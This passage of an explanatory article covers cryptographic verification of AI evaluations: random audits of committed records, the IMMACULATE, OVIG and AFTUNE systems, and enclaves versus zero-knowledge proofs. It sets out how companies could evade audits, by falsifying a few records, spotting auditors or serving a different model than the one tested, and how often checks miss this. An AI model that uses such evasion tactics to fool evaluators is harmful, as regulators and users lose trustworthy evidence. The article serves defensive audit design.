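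Repeatable answers are also hard to provide. Graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. This tiny difference can lead a language model to choose a different word, which then changes the rest of the answer. Guo and colleagues consider exact repetition infeasible for a commercial service. However, it is possible under controlled conditions. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely on it for part of their system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, using identical hardware and software.

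### Opening 60 records out of 1,000

Running every test in an enclave may be impractical for the largest models. A company could instead run the evaluation on ordinary computers and commit to all the records, for example with a Merkle tree. An auditor would then choose records at random for the company to open.

If a fraction f of the records is false and the auditor opens k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

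1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the records are false and the auditor opens k of them at random, the chance that all k are genuine is (1 − f)^k. If 5 percent are false and the auditor opens 60, the chance of missing every false record is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 95 percent. The formula assumes a very large set of records. In a set of 1,000, the chance of finding at least one is slightly higher, about 96 percent, because the auditor never opens the same record twice.

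| False records | Chance that 60 openings find at least one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |

To detect a given share of false records, an auditor needs to open about as many records out of a million as out of a thousand, which makes the method practical for large evaluations. It is less likely to catch fraud when changing a few records is enough to alter the result. In the drug-interaction example, editing 20 of the 1,000 answers, or 2 percent, raised the average to the pass mark. An auditor who opened 60 records would have about a 30 percent chance of missing all 20.

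The auditor must choose which records to check after the company has committed to them. If the company knew the choice beforehand, it could falsify only the records that won't be checked. Jin and colleagues warn that even starting an audit while the work is still going on can reveal which parts the auditor tends to check. They recommend waiting until all the commitments are in. The choice could then depend on a later output of a public randomness beacon, so that neither side controls which records are checked.

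The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every false record it examines. Because a company can commit to invented answers, the auditor has to check whether the registered model could have produced each one. If this check catches only a fraction d of the false records, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − f × d)^k.

### Three systems for random audits

Guo and colleagues built IMMACULATE to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly run a cheaper one. The company first publishes a commitment to its full-precision model. An auditor then sends questions while posing as an ordinary customer. With each answer, the company returns a commitment to the logits, the scores the model used to pick each token (a word or part of a word). The auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof only after receiving these commitments.

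The proof avoids the rounding problem by following the answer the customer received. At each step, it uses the same token as the original run and measures how far the original probabilities are from those of the registered model. In an honest run of Llama 3 70B, 0.017 percent of the steps had large gaps. This rose to 1.7 percent when the server used less precise arithmetic and to 11 percent when it used a much smaller model.

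On single requests, the check caught a substituted model 42 to 99 percent of the time, but less precise arithmetic only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore assume a cautious detection rate of 1 percent when they calculate how many audits are needed. If the company cheats on 10 percent of requests, each audit then has a 0.1 percent chance of catching it, and about 3,000 audits give a 95 percent chance of at least one detection.

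They also want to avoid accusing an honest company because of a rounding error, so they would tolerate up to three suspicious results among each day's 3,000 audits. Under that rule, the same cheating company would be caught on only about one day in three, but it would almost certainly be caught within a month.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for companies that outsource the training of a model. The contractor trains the model, saves evidence at regular intervals and records a commitment to that evidence on a blockchain. A committee then replays intervals chosen at random after the commitment is recorded. It compares its gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the model, with the contractor's, allowing for differences that an honest contractor's hardware would cause. The contractor pays a deposit beforehand and loses it if the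 committee finds cheating. None of the attacks in the paper's tests succeeded. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage by a factor of 1,996.

Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, audits both additional training and the finished model's answers. Large models do not fit into most enclaves, so AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks and commits to the numbers that pass between them. An enclave can later recompute any block without holding the entire model. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the client checks ten, the client has about a 65 percent chance of finding a false one. A careful attacker would change as few blocks as possible, and the same check would miss a single false block 99 percent of the time.

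| System | Measured overhead | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Under 1% of the service's capacity; proving an audited answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing it | The company cheats to save money, on at least 10% of requests, and cannot recognize the auditor, who is honest |
| Su and colleagues | 14.3% more computation, excluding the initial calibration | Most of the committee is honest, nobody can predict the selection, and everyone acts in their own financial interest |
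| Jin and colleagues | 11 to 36% more training time for language models | The enclaves and hash functions are secure, and the original model's digest is public |

IMMACULATE assumes that a company won't make substitutions that cost it more, which limits what the method can show about an evaluation. The assumption fits a company that passes a test with a good model and then sells a cheaper one, but not a company that secretly uses a larger model only for test questions. Posing as a customer is a good defense against this, but evaluators are easy to recognize because they often send hundreds of unusual questions at once.

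The overhead figures are also low because Guo and colleagues assume that auditors would request IMMACULATE's slow proofs for fewer than one in 100,000 answers. They designed the system to work without special hardware, but the prototype produced its proofs in an Intel enclave, so the measurements do not show how much overhead purely mathematical proofs would add.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

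A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. For an AI evaluation, the company would prove the statement "I know a set of weights that has this digest and gives this answer to this question". The digest, the question and the answer can be public, while the weights stay secret.

Put simply, the company rewrites the computation as additions and multiplications. It then encodes the intermediate results in a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 5, and commits to it. The verifier asks for the polynomial's value at a random point. If the company cheated at any step, its polynomial will differ from every valid one. Two different polynomials whose highest power is one million can have the same value at no more than a million points, and the verifier chooses from more than 2²⁵⁰ points, so a false proof has almost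 no chance of passing. Extra random numbers keep the disclosed values from revealing the weights.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares such proofs with enclaves. A very simple statistical model produced one result in 4.7 microseconds, but proving that result with one proof system took 594 milliseconds, about 126,000 times as long. A proof for an image model with 3.5 million parameters took 7.8 seconds. The paper also cites studies in which image models took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as usual when run in enclaves.

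| | Attestation by an enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what users must trust | The chip's manufacturer and firmware, and often the cloud provider | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Cost compared with an ordinary run | From under 5% extra to about twice as much | About 10,000 to 100,000 times as much for very small models |
| Model size | A model that fits on one 80-gigabyte chip in the Gemini pilots; larger models need several linked enclaves | 3.5 million parameters in Scaramuzza and colleagues' tests; 13 billion in work that Jin and colleagues cite |

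For now, enclaves are the only practical way to cover every answer in a test of a large commercial model. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to occasional audits where nobody wants to trust a chip manufacturer. An auditor can check a stored proof months later in a fraction of a second, even if the company has since switched off its servers.

Like a digest on a website, a proof applies only to the model the company committed to. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that the company's service may be running a different model. They compare this risk to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road. Attestation of the running service can help reduce the risk, so some audits may need both a proof and attestation.

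Random selection also reduces the time needed for proofs. Jin and colleagues report that proving one token from a 13-billion-parameter model can take up to 15 minutes. If the drug-interaction model were that size and gave one-token answers, proving all 1,000 answers would take up to 250 hours. Proving 60 that an auditor picked at random would take up to 15 hours. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs before a developer releases the deposited model, when outsiders cannot yet rerun the tests.
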